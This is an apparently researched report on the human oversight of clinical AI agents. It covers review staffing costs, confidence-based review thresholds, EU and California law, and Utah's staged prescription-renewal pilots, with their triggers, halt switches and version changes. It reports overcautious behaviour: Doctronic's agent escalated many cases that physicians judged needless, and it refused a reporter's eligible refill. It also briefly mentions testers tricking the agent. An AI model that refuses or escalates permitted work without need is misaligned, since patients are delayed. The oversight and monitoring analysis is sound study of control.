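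The Mount Sinai team also estimated that preparing a patient took 8.9 minutes of nursing time with Sofiya, including transcript review and callbacks, compared with 20 minutes before. El Arab and colleagues explain why this comparison is weak. The 20 minutes came from nurses' own estimates, while the team calculated the 8.9 minutes from the time between nurses' signatures on successive reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more. Some of those gaps must have been lunch breaks, but others may have been time spent on the hardest patients. The study also had no comparison group of patients whom nurses phoned in the usual way during the same period.

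Even if 8.9 minutes per patient is right, that is a lot of oversight. At that rate, the example service would need 11.4 full-time nurses, slightly more than it would need to listen to every call live, because the 8.9 minutes include callbacks and paperwork. Without an agent, it would need 25.6 full-time nurses at 20 minutes per patient. The saving at Mount Sinai itself was modest because the unit is small. Its director reported saving 200 nursing hours over five months, or 40 hours a month, which is about a third of one full-time post.

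There are no comparable figures for UC San Diego Health's colonoscopy calls. The health system reports that no-shows and late cancellations fell during a pilot of several weeks, and that the calls identified which patients needed a nurse. Nurses still make the follow-up calls that require personal advice. Staff also met daily during the roll-out to fix problems, and estimates rarely include this kind of oversight work. The health system doesn't say how many follow-up calls nurses made or how long they took, so its claim that nurses now work more efficiently is plausible but unmeasured.

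Unanswered calls are another hidden cost. Healthcare Innovation's *Atlantic Health Implements AI Agents to Enhance Colonoscopy Patient Outreach* reports that 43 percent of patients answered and confirmed their identity in the first 30 days of colonoscopy calls at Atlantic Health, a New Jersey health system. The hospital and its supplier describe significant savings, but the amount depends on what happens to the other 57 percent. If a nurse has to phone them all, the agent has replaced fewer than half of the calls.

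Recent studies often count contacts with patients without recording how long they take. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, published in October 2026, four surgeons and two cardiologists reviewed patients' data every day. Each patient needed an average of 6.5 remote consultations over 30 days, but nobody recorded how long these or the daily reviews took. In another trial that El Arab and colleagues review, specialists' consultations fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes when an AI had interviewed the patient first. The interview itself took 3.51 minutes, and the doctors also had to read its report, so the trial doesn't show that anyone's total work decreased.

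El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports and found no good evidence that such systems reduce nurses' work once checking, correcting and follow-up are included. Hardly any studies have measured all of that work, so the finding doesn't show that the systems increase it either.

Reviewers have rarely been timed, but *Implantable cardiac monitors* reports that nine reviewers at five sites checked an average of 105 heart-monitor recordings an hour, or 34 seconds each. The paper uses the same kind of formula as above to estimate that 100 patients who each send 0.4 recordings a day create 23 minutes of work a day. But the speed ranged from 27 recordings an hour at the slowest site to 150 at the fastest. If staff who monitor phone calls varied as widely, an estimate of five posts could be off by several in either direction. A service should time its own staff for a week or two before it sets a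 budget.

### How the reliability target drives the review

The formula takes the share reviewed as given, but that share should depend on how reliable the whole service has to be. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to calculate it in *READY or Not*. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patients' records. In one type of audit, the agent decided whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a certain confidence would stand, and the rest would go to a human reviewer.

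The reliability of agent and reviewer together is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right. Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the confidence threshold that met a target with the least review. They then tested that threshold on the other half.

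Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent. But to reach 76 percent reliability, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6 percent of its cases and GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviewing time.

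Confidence scores have to be fine-grained as well as informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores took only five different values, and only reviewing everything met the target. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9 percent. It barely reached 76 percent on the test cases, and the margin was too small to rule out chance.

The share of cases that people must review rises steeply with the reliability target. At a target of 85 percent, people would have had to review more than 90 percent of every agent's cases. Part of the reason is that Chatrath and colleagues, to be safe, chose thresholds that beat the target by 5 percentage points on the first half of the cases, so a target of 85 percent required 90 percent on those cases. They assumed that human reviewers were also 90 percent accurate, and no agent's accepted verdicts were that accurate, so almost every case had to go to a human. With the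 margin, 95 percent of the chosen thresholds met the target on the test cases, compared with only 46 percent without it.

The assumed 90 percent reviewer accuracy also limits reliability to 90 percent when every case is reviewed, and adding staff won't raise it. Chatrath and colleagues didn't test any human reviewers, so the limit could be higher or lower in practice. They calculate that Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76 percent target with reviewers who were right 68 percent of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who were right about 80 percent of the time.

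In the formula, the reviewer's verdict replaces the agent's. If the agent is right in 95 percent of cases and the reviewer in 90, sending a case to the reviewer therefore makes the result worse on average. A reviewer who changed only clear mistakes could still help.

A phone service faces a similar ceiling. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of calls, and monitors catch half of the mistakes in the calls they review and correct them in time. Reviewing every transcript takes 667 hours a month and still leaves mistakes in 1 percent of calls. If training or a better form raised the share that monitors catch to 80 percent, they could reach the same 1 percent by reviewing five calls in eight, which takes 417 hours. This would save 250 hours a month, or nearly two posts.

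### Physician, nurse or administrator

Because wages differ, the plan that takes the fewest hours may not cost the least. Suppose, for illustration, that a physician's hour costs three times as much as a nurse's, and an administrator's hour costs half as much as a nurse's. The table shows four ways to review the monthly sample of 1,000 calls.

| Who reviews | Staff time | Cost in nurse hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
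| Physician | 67 hours | 200 |
| Nurse | 67 hours | 67 |
| Nurse, who refers 5 percent to a physician for ten minutes each | 67 nurse hours and 8 physician hours | 92 |
| Administrator for two minutes on identity, checklist and courtesy, then nurse for three minutes on clinical content | 33 administrator hours and 50 nurse hours | 67 |

Having a nurse review calls first costs less than half as much as using physicians throughout. Adding an administrator saves no money here, because two people have to open and understand each call. It would save money only if the administrator's part of the review were long, since a nurse still has to check the clinical content of every call. Administrators are probably more useful for chasing unanswered calls and checking that bookings went through.

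A trial of implanted heart recorders supports the nurse-first pattern, though it tested neither nurses nor AI agents. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* found that remote monitoring took about as much total staff time as clinic visits. Physicians' workload rose when they handled all the transmissions and phone calls themselves, but not when technicians reviewed the transmissions first and passed on only their concerns.

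Physician oversight is worth its cost when a decision requires a physician. AMIE's chats and g-AMIE's drafts required one because they dealt with possible diagnoses, even though approving a draft took less time than a full consultation. A call about bowel preparation rarely needs a physician's decision.

Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need to be willing to intervene as well as competent and licensed, and that this willingness depends on how responsible they feel and how much risk they tolerate. Overseers also need to coordinate when several people share the job. A nurse may see a problem and assume that the physician who gets the summary will deal with it, while the physician assumes that the nurse already has. The service should therefore name one person who decides.

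### What the law says about the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). Neither article requires the overseer to be a physician or a nurse, but a hospital would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support if it gave a nurse 10,000 transcripts and no time to read them.

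Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the obligations, which Dennstädt and colleagues, writing a month earlier, still expected in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, where both articles stand. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

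| High-risk system | Obligations apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The date that matters to a hospital depends on what its agent does. Dennstädt and colleagues class patient triage algorithms as high-risk, chatbots that give general health information as limited-risk, and appointment scheduling as minimal-risk. A colonoscopy agent that only reads out instructions may therefore fall outside both articles, while one that decides whether dizziness needs a nurse may not. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

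California gives providers a reason to use licensed reviewers. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can drop the disclaimer if a nurse or physician approves the draft, but not if a trained administrator does. Calls from a phone agent still need the disclaimer, since nobody reviews what it says before the patient hears it. The rule doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

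The exemption depends on genuine review, but the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the faulty drafts. Patients who receive a faulty draft without a disclaimer have less reason to question it than patients who know a machine wrote it.

### Saved hours and added work

Health systems argue that they don't have enough people to make these calls. Adams and colleagues point to staff shortages and growing administrative demands, which make it hard to give every patient a proper conversation. Annapoorna Kini, who runs Mount Sinai's catheterisation unit, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant* that Sofiya is available at all hours, never calls in sick and has endless patience. On this view, patients who didn't get an imperfect call would often get no call, and heavy oversight would end the benefit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026),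 a legal paper, likewise observes that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the reason for using an agent.

Developers promise larger time savings than hospitals have reported. Hippocratic AI advertises that its inpatient agent saves more than three hours per nurse per day (*Nurse Co-Pilot*). At three hours a shift, a nurse who works 11 shifts a month would save 33 hours, nearly as much as Sofiya saved the whole Mount Sinai unit. The two agents do different work, but a hospital should ask how the company measured the three hours and whether the figure accounts for time spent checking the agent's work. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that AI note-takers did not save the hours people expected.

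Many nurses see the same technology as extra work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be in danger. Kaiser says it tests and monitors these tools rigorously. In *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, which concerns human nurses working by video, bedside nurses complained that managers tried to count their remote colleagues towards the ward's staffing. Hospitals could likewise count nurses who review an agent's decisions as available for patients.

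The second complaint is about surveillance. Seven current and former Kaiser call-centre nurses told The Markup that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*). One had stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, and worried about her average call time. In 2024, Kaiser also tested software that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser denies using average call times to assess performance and says that humans oversee its tools. A public records request in 2024 returned no patient complaints about call times, although patients may not know why a nurse hurried.

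These nurses were answering patients' calls, not monitoring an agent, but monitors could easily face the same pressure. A log of review times helps to expose careless reviews, but it can also become a speed target, and monitors who have to meet one will miss more errors. A service can avoid this by using the log only to find reviews that are too short.

Counting the hours could settle the dispute over them. Suppose nurses used to make the example service's 10,000 monthly calls at eight minutes each, which took 1,333 hours. If the agent makes the calls, nurses read every transcript and 5 percent of patients need ten minutes of a nurse's help, the nurses' work falls to 750 hours a month. If half of the patients need that help, it rises to 1,500 hours, more than before the agent. Health systems and nurses could therefore both be describing their own experience accurately. A fair count would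 start before the agent is deployed and include callbacks, unanswered calls, meetings and the time nurses on other wards spend helping patients the agent has confused.

Oversight also requires deciding who is responsible, which a count of staff hours doesn't settle. El Arab and colleagues note that the International Council of Nurses holds nurses personally accountable for their practice. But a nurse who signs off an agent's calls may have had no say in its script, its escalation rules or the number of calls in the queue. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, two-thirds of the nurses said that their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's, and six in ten didn't trust their employer to put patient safety first when using AI. The respondents may not represent all nurses, but oversight would be weaker even if only a minority expected trouble for overruling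 the software.

In spring 2026, California lawmakers were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override an automated recommendation. A hospital can give its monitors the same protection without waiting for a law, and can also authorize them to stop the agent's calls without asking a manager first.

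## Deciding when to loosen, tighten or withdraw oversight

Close review is expensive, so an organisation whose agent has performed well will want to do less of it. It needs conditions for doing so that depend on evidence, not on elapsed time or staff workload. Utah has written such conditions into public agreements with companies whose agents renew or write prescriptions. These agreements are the main public example of planned loosening of oversight, and other organisations can learn from both their strengths and their weaknesses.

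### Doctronic's three phases

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules for one company to find out whether the rules should change. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

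The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all three parties signed despite its title, has an attached proposal that describes how the agent handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

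| Phase | Length in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | From then on | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The phases move from prior approval through retrospective review of everything to sampled review. In addition, an LLM judge screens every interaction.

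Press reports gave figures that differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described 250 reviews in each class of drug, after which the agent would work alone. Fortune (2026) reported 250 reviews per category, followed by a random 10 percent sample. Both omit the 1,000 retrospective reviews in phase two, and Fortune's 10 percent is only the top of the agreed range. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10 percent sample in phase two, which contradicts the agreement.

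Utah has changed its rule for advancing a group of medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group can now advance only after 250 prescriptions within it, and the office must still approve the move.

The change closes a serious gap. Under the old rule, most of the first 250 patients might have wanted blood pressure tablets, and the agent could then have moved on to renewing blood thinners when physicians had checked few of its renewals for those drugs. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so if these are the groups, phase one now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions. But a class can still be too broad. The inflammation and pain class includes ibuprofen, asthma inhalers and prednisone, so a long run of good ibuprofen renewals could help qualify prednisone for phase two.

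Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch, and no move to phase two appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The first 12-month term ended in October. The office can extend it, but said in answers published that month that it still had to decide whether to do so.

### The first five months

The state has released results for the first five months of phase one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent, and physicians judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate. The reports give no case counts, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

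| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Found it overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians therefore agreed with about 85 percent of all the agent's decisions. The 65 renewals they questioned matter most for safety. The 87 needless escalations delayed patients, but the office welcomed caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce that caution.

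A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with the agent. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91 to 97 percent. But this method can only raise the figure, because the approved renewals got no second review. The physicians often disagreed, so a second review of those renewals would probably have produced some new objections.

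The disagreements may have been mild. Doctronic rated them on a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incident. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the agent. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

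Doctronic also advertises a 99.2 percent match with clinicians. That figure comes from the company's own comparison of treatment plans in 500 urgent care visits, so it is weak evidence about renewals.

### Legion, August and Nolla

Utah has since approved more pilots, some with stricter terms. Legion Health's agent renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce describes hard stops that force the agent to hand the patient to a clinician if there are signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

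Nolla Health's agent goes beyond renewals by writing first prescriptions. It scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. It may not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe acne. It began on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of each stage.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
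| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients, with two physicians reviewing each prescription |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| Sampled review | 5 to 10 percent a month | A random sample each month | At least 10 percent a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98 percent, then over 99 percent | At least 95 percent, and no missed hard stops |

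Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including the share of requests that the agent approves, but sets no targets. The office can therefore decide afterwards what is good enough. Doctronic's 91 percent would fail both of the other companies' tests, and even its 97 percent would fail Legion's, although the companies' tasks differ and they may count disagreements differently.

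August AI's agent will renew prescriptions for maintenance drugs for stable adults. Licensed prescribers will at first check each refill before the patient gets it, and will switch to checking refills afterward only in later phases (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor physiotherapy, with physiotherapists reviewing the plans at first. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human review.

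*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced these pilots together with outside evaluators. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs that omit patients' names and try to break the agents' safeguards. This is a clear improvement on figures from a company's own physicians. But these logs don't show what happened to patients afterwards, so the evaluators will also need data on outcomes.

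### What 100, 250 or 500 reviews can show

Utah's thresholds are large enough to expose an agent that often makes mistakes but too small to rule out rare harm. The table uses the 3/*n* bound for *n* reviews without a harmful decision. Its third column assumes that reviewers miss half of the harmful decisions they review.

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible rate of harmful decisions | The same, if reviewers notice half | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error occurs at all |
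| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 71% |

Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on the drug. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told reporters that the most likely side effects of its acne treatments are redness, dryness and peeling. For these treatments, 100 reviews may be enough to begin with, but that would be far too few for a blood thinner, where one wrong renewal could cause a fatal bleed.

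An agreement rate measured on few patients is also imprecise. An agent that physicians would agree with 93 percent of the time in the long run still has about a 29 percent chance of reaching at least 95 percent agreement on its first 100 patients. The office's description of the test for Nolla refers to "hundreds of cases", which would make passing by chance less likely.

Nolla's second condition, no missed hard stops, is a weak test unless enough patients should trigger one. Suppose 3 of 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, and the agent misses a fifth of such cases on average. The probability that it catches all three is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so a dangerous agent would pass about half the time. Simulated patients could supply 100 such cases in an afternoon.

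### Why agreement isn't safety

Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about black stools, a sign of bleeding, both the agent and the physician might approve the renewal of a blood thinner. They would then agree because they lacked the same information. The experiments on automation bias suggest that physicians who see the agent's recommendation first may also defer to it.

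An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Legion can pass its second stage with nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. Its agreement rate would be 99.1 percent whether those nine were harmless disagreements over paperwork or dangerous renewals for suicidal patients. A pass mark should therefore include a separate limit on serious errors.

The State of Utah told the licensing board in its *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's agent as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable test of whether the agent behaves like a physician. It would be a good test of safety only if physicians' own renewals were safe, and the state has no measured rate of harm for those. Measuring harm would require following patients for weeks or months after renewals approved by either a physician or the agent. Doctronic has to report harm only when it learns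 of it, and a patient who faints at home may never connect the fainting with a renewal.

### The dispute in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about Doctronic's agreement only after the agent was live. On 20 April, it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision that requires a practitioner to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and judge whether the drug still works. Without this review, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May.

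The next day, the state refused to halt the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to the call for an immediate halt, provided the physicians reviewed the renewals carefully. It answered the board's underlying objection less well, because in phase three the agent will make at least 90 percent of its renewals without a clinician reassessing them at the time.

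Relations have improved since then. The board and the office have formed a working group, and the state has removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from Doctronic's list. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews at Nolla.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to prescribing without a physician's input. Becker's Hospital Review reports concerns that an AI might miss a subtle sign or an interaction, and that people with addictions might manipulate it. The ban on controlled substances addresses much of the concern about manipulation, but not the risk of missed signs or interactions. Whyte later told the Los Angeles Times that AI prescribers should have to meet standards as high as those for humans, and doubted that they could.

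The case for the pilot rests on access and cost. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. But an easier renewal can't address most of the reasons people stop taking medicines, such as side effects and forgetfulness.

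The agent may also refill prescriptions less automatically than the price suggests. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter asked for a refill of a normally eligible drug, but the agent refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor.

The memorandum contains more concessions to the board than the April letter. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether a patient's kidney function has worsened since. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic treats, but decided against requiring a full medical record because that would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

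The office defends this choice by arguing that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. Clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a pharmacist at the counter can see and question the patient.

Much of the disagreement is about what Doctronic's patients would have done without the agent. The agent has to be about as safe as an attentive physician if patients would otherwise have seen one, but a less careful renewal might still leave them better off if they would otherwise have run out of tablets. The office doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It may therefore have to decide whether to loosen oversight before it knows what patients gain from the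 agent.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* about the longer-term risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. TechTarget also reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called in *Health Affairs* for a licensing system for AI with common standards of readiness, as there is for physicians. Utah is considering a similar system. Its slides to the board describe one possible model, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then monitor a "digital residency".

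Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. If the FDA changed its position, it could end the pilots regardless of their results.

### Who is liable

Doctronic's agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the agent. An injured patient keeps every legal remedy against the company, and the company must cover claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. The state gives up only its power to enforce certain licensing rules.

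The position of the physician named on the prescription is less clear. The office requires a licensed prescriber of record for every renewal, but the licensing division has promised not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the agent, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The promise doesn't protect the clinician from malpractice claims, so in phase three a patient could sue a physician who had never seen the renewal.

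In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called on Doctronic to remove the first clause and exempt renewals from the cap. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers AI.

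A court would still have to decide how to divide responsibility between the company and the physician. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled this, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A hospital that buys an agent shouldn't wait for the first lawsuit, because its contract can name who pays for harm at each level of oversight, including the level at which nobody reviews most cases.

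### Setting the criteria

An organisation can improve on Utah's thresholds by working backwards from the harm it is trying to prevent.

1. Divide the agent's work by task and by patient group, and decide on each combination separately. Good results with English-speaking patients who need directions don't justify less review for Spanish-speaking patients who take insulin.
2. For each combination, write down the worst plausible harm, whether staff could undo it, and the highest acceptable rate.
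3. Calculate how many clean reviews that rate requires, allowing for the share of errors that monitors miss.
4. Test rare dangers on purpose, with simulated patients who should trigger each hard stop.
5. Follow up a random group of patients to find out what happened to them.
6. Let somebody who gains nothing from faster progress make the decision. If the evidence falls short, the level of oversight stays where it is.
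7. Change one thing at a time, either the number of patients or the amount of review.

Utah has begun to apply the first step. In its memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic's agent ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. The agent would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also have to see a physician at about 90 days. These conditions would continue even if the agent performed well on other drugs.

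The third step can show that a task should always require prior approval. The table gives invented limits for the example service, assuming that monitors notice 70 percent of errors.

| Task | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean reviews needed | Loosest oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival times and parking | 1 in 100 | About 430 | A small random sample |
| Standard bowel preparation | 1 in 500 | About 2,100 | A larger sample and every flagged call |
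| Changes to a medicine | 1 in 10,000 | About 43,000 | Prior approval |

If 1,000 calls a month involve changing a medicine, collecting 43,000 clean reviews would take more than three and a half years. The developers would change the agent during that time, so the early reviews would no longer count.

Alan's staged launch of Mo illustrates the last step. The company gradually offered the agent to more members while doctors kept supervising their conversations. If Alan had cut the review at the same time and complaints had then risen, the company couldn't have told whether the new patients or the lighter review had caused the rise.

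An organisation may eventually withdraw human review from a harmless task, such as giving parking directions, and rely on complaints and automated checks. For clinical tasks, it should keep reviewing at least a small random sample, because otherwise nobody could tell that a once-reliable agent had deteriorated. The agreed review schedules for Doctronic, Legion and Nolla all end with some review still in place.

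### Returning to closer review

A service should write its triggers for tightening oversight at the same time as its criteria for loosening it, because staff who have just loosened oversight will be reluctant to tighten it again. The triggers below would suit the example service.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for loosening again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One error that could have killed a patient or put them in hospital | Prior approval for that task, and a search of past calls for the same error | Developers have found the cause, and the agent passes new tests |
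| Ten or more errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 calls | Review of every call | The error rate is back under its limit in a new sample |
| Escalations suddenly fall by half | Random review of calls the agent didn't escalate | Staff can explain the fall |
| Monitors catch fewer planted errors | No further loosening, and a second review of recent passes | Monitors reach their earlier level |
| Logs go missing or reviews fall behind | Fewer calls, or none | Monitors have caught up |

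The trigger of ten errors in the second row is a compromise between detecting a rise in errors early and avoiding false alarms. If the acceptable error rate is 0.5 percent, a monthly sample of 1,000 calls will contain five errors on average, assuming for simplicity that monitors notice them all. Chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3 percent of months, or one false alarm every two and a half years. If the true rate doubled to 1 percent, the sample would reach the trigger in the first month 54 percent of the time and within two months 79 percent of the time. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but would send staff back to full review more often when the error rate had not risen.

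Small review samples are poor triggers for tightening oversight because they can easily miss harmful errors. If Doctronic's agent renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month in phase three, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. If 1 percent of renewals contained harmful errors, physicians would have a 40 to 63 percent chance of seeing at least one in a month. Most warnings would have to come from complaints, pharmacists' reports and follow-up calls.

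Oversight of Nolla tightens automatically when a serious incident is reported. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies running this type of pilot to report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. Such a report immediately pauses the agent's independent work, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's original agreement has no automatic pause. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may first ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agent could keep running in the meantime.

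Companies also need a reason to let their agents escalate. The office says that its agreements give a company nothing to gain from escalating less. Doctronic's prices seem to conflict with this, because the company charges for renewals but offers patients a free video consultation when the agent refuses to renew. An auditor should therefore look more closely at a falling escalation rate, even when the agreement rate remains high.

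### The halt switch

Any monitor should be able to stop the agent at once, without waiting for a monthly meeting or proving that the agent is at fault. The off switch should work at several levels, so that a nurse who finds a wrong fasting time can stop the colonoscopy calls without stopping the agent's flu vaccination reminders.

Staff need to decide beforehand what happens to patients who are talking to the agent when it is halted. For most faults, the agent can end the call after telling the patient that a nurse will call back. It shouldn't just go silent, particularly if the patient has just described chest pain. A physician needs to take over pending prescription renewals, because running out of a heart medicine could hurt a patient more than the fault that caused the halt.

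The switch is usable only if people can do the work without the agent. If the example service employs only enough monitors to read a 10 percent sample, it can't return to full review unless it cuts its calls from 10,000 to 1,000 a month. It should either arrange extra staff in advance or plan to make that cut. The service could test the arrangement with a yearly drill in which staff stop the agent for an hour without warning.

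Utah's final remedy is to end an agreement, which the office can do at any time and for any reason. The waived rules then apply to the company again.

### After the agent changes

Evidence about an agent applies only to the version that produced it. The AMIE study in Boston changed models halfway through, so its 100 chats without a stop amount to about 50 for each model, and the highest plausible stop rate for either is about 6 percent. Physicians continued to watch every chat, so the switch endangered nobody. In a service that had already moved to sampled review, most patients would have used the new model without supervision.

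Doctronic's agreement doesn't resolve this problem. The company's proposal promises regular updates and continuous improvement, but it doesn't require physicians to repeat the 250 or 1,000 reviews after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians had found overly cautious. If the tuned agent approved all of those cases, which make up 87 of every 1,000 requests, about one in nine of its renewals would be of a kind the earlier version never approved. These would be borderline cases, where mistakes are more likely than in routine renewals.

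New drugs should also start with prior approval. Matt Pavelle, Oskowitz's co-founder, hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the agent has proved safe. The state's rule moves whole groups of medicines between phases but doesn't specify which phase a drug added to a group later would start in.

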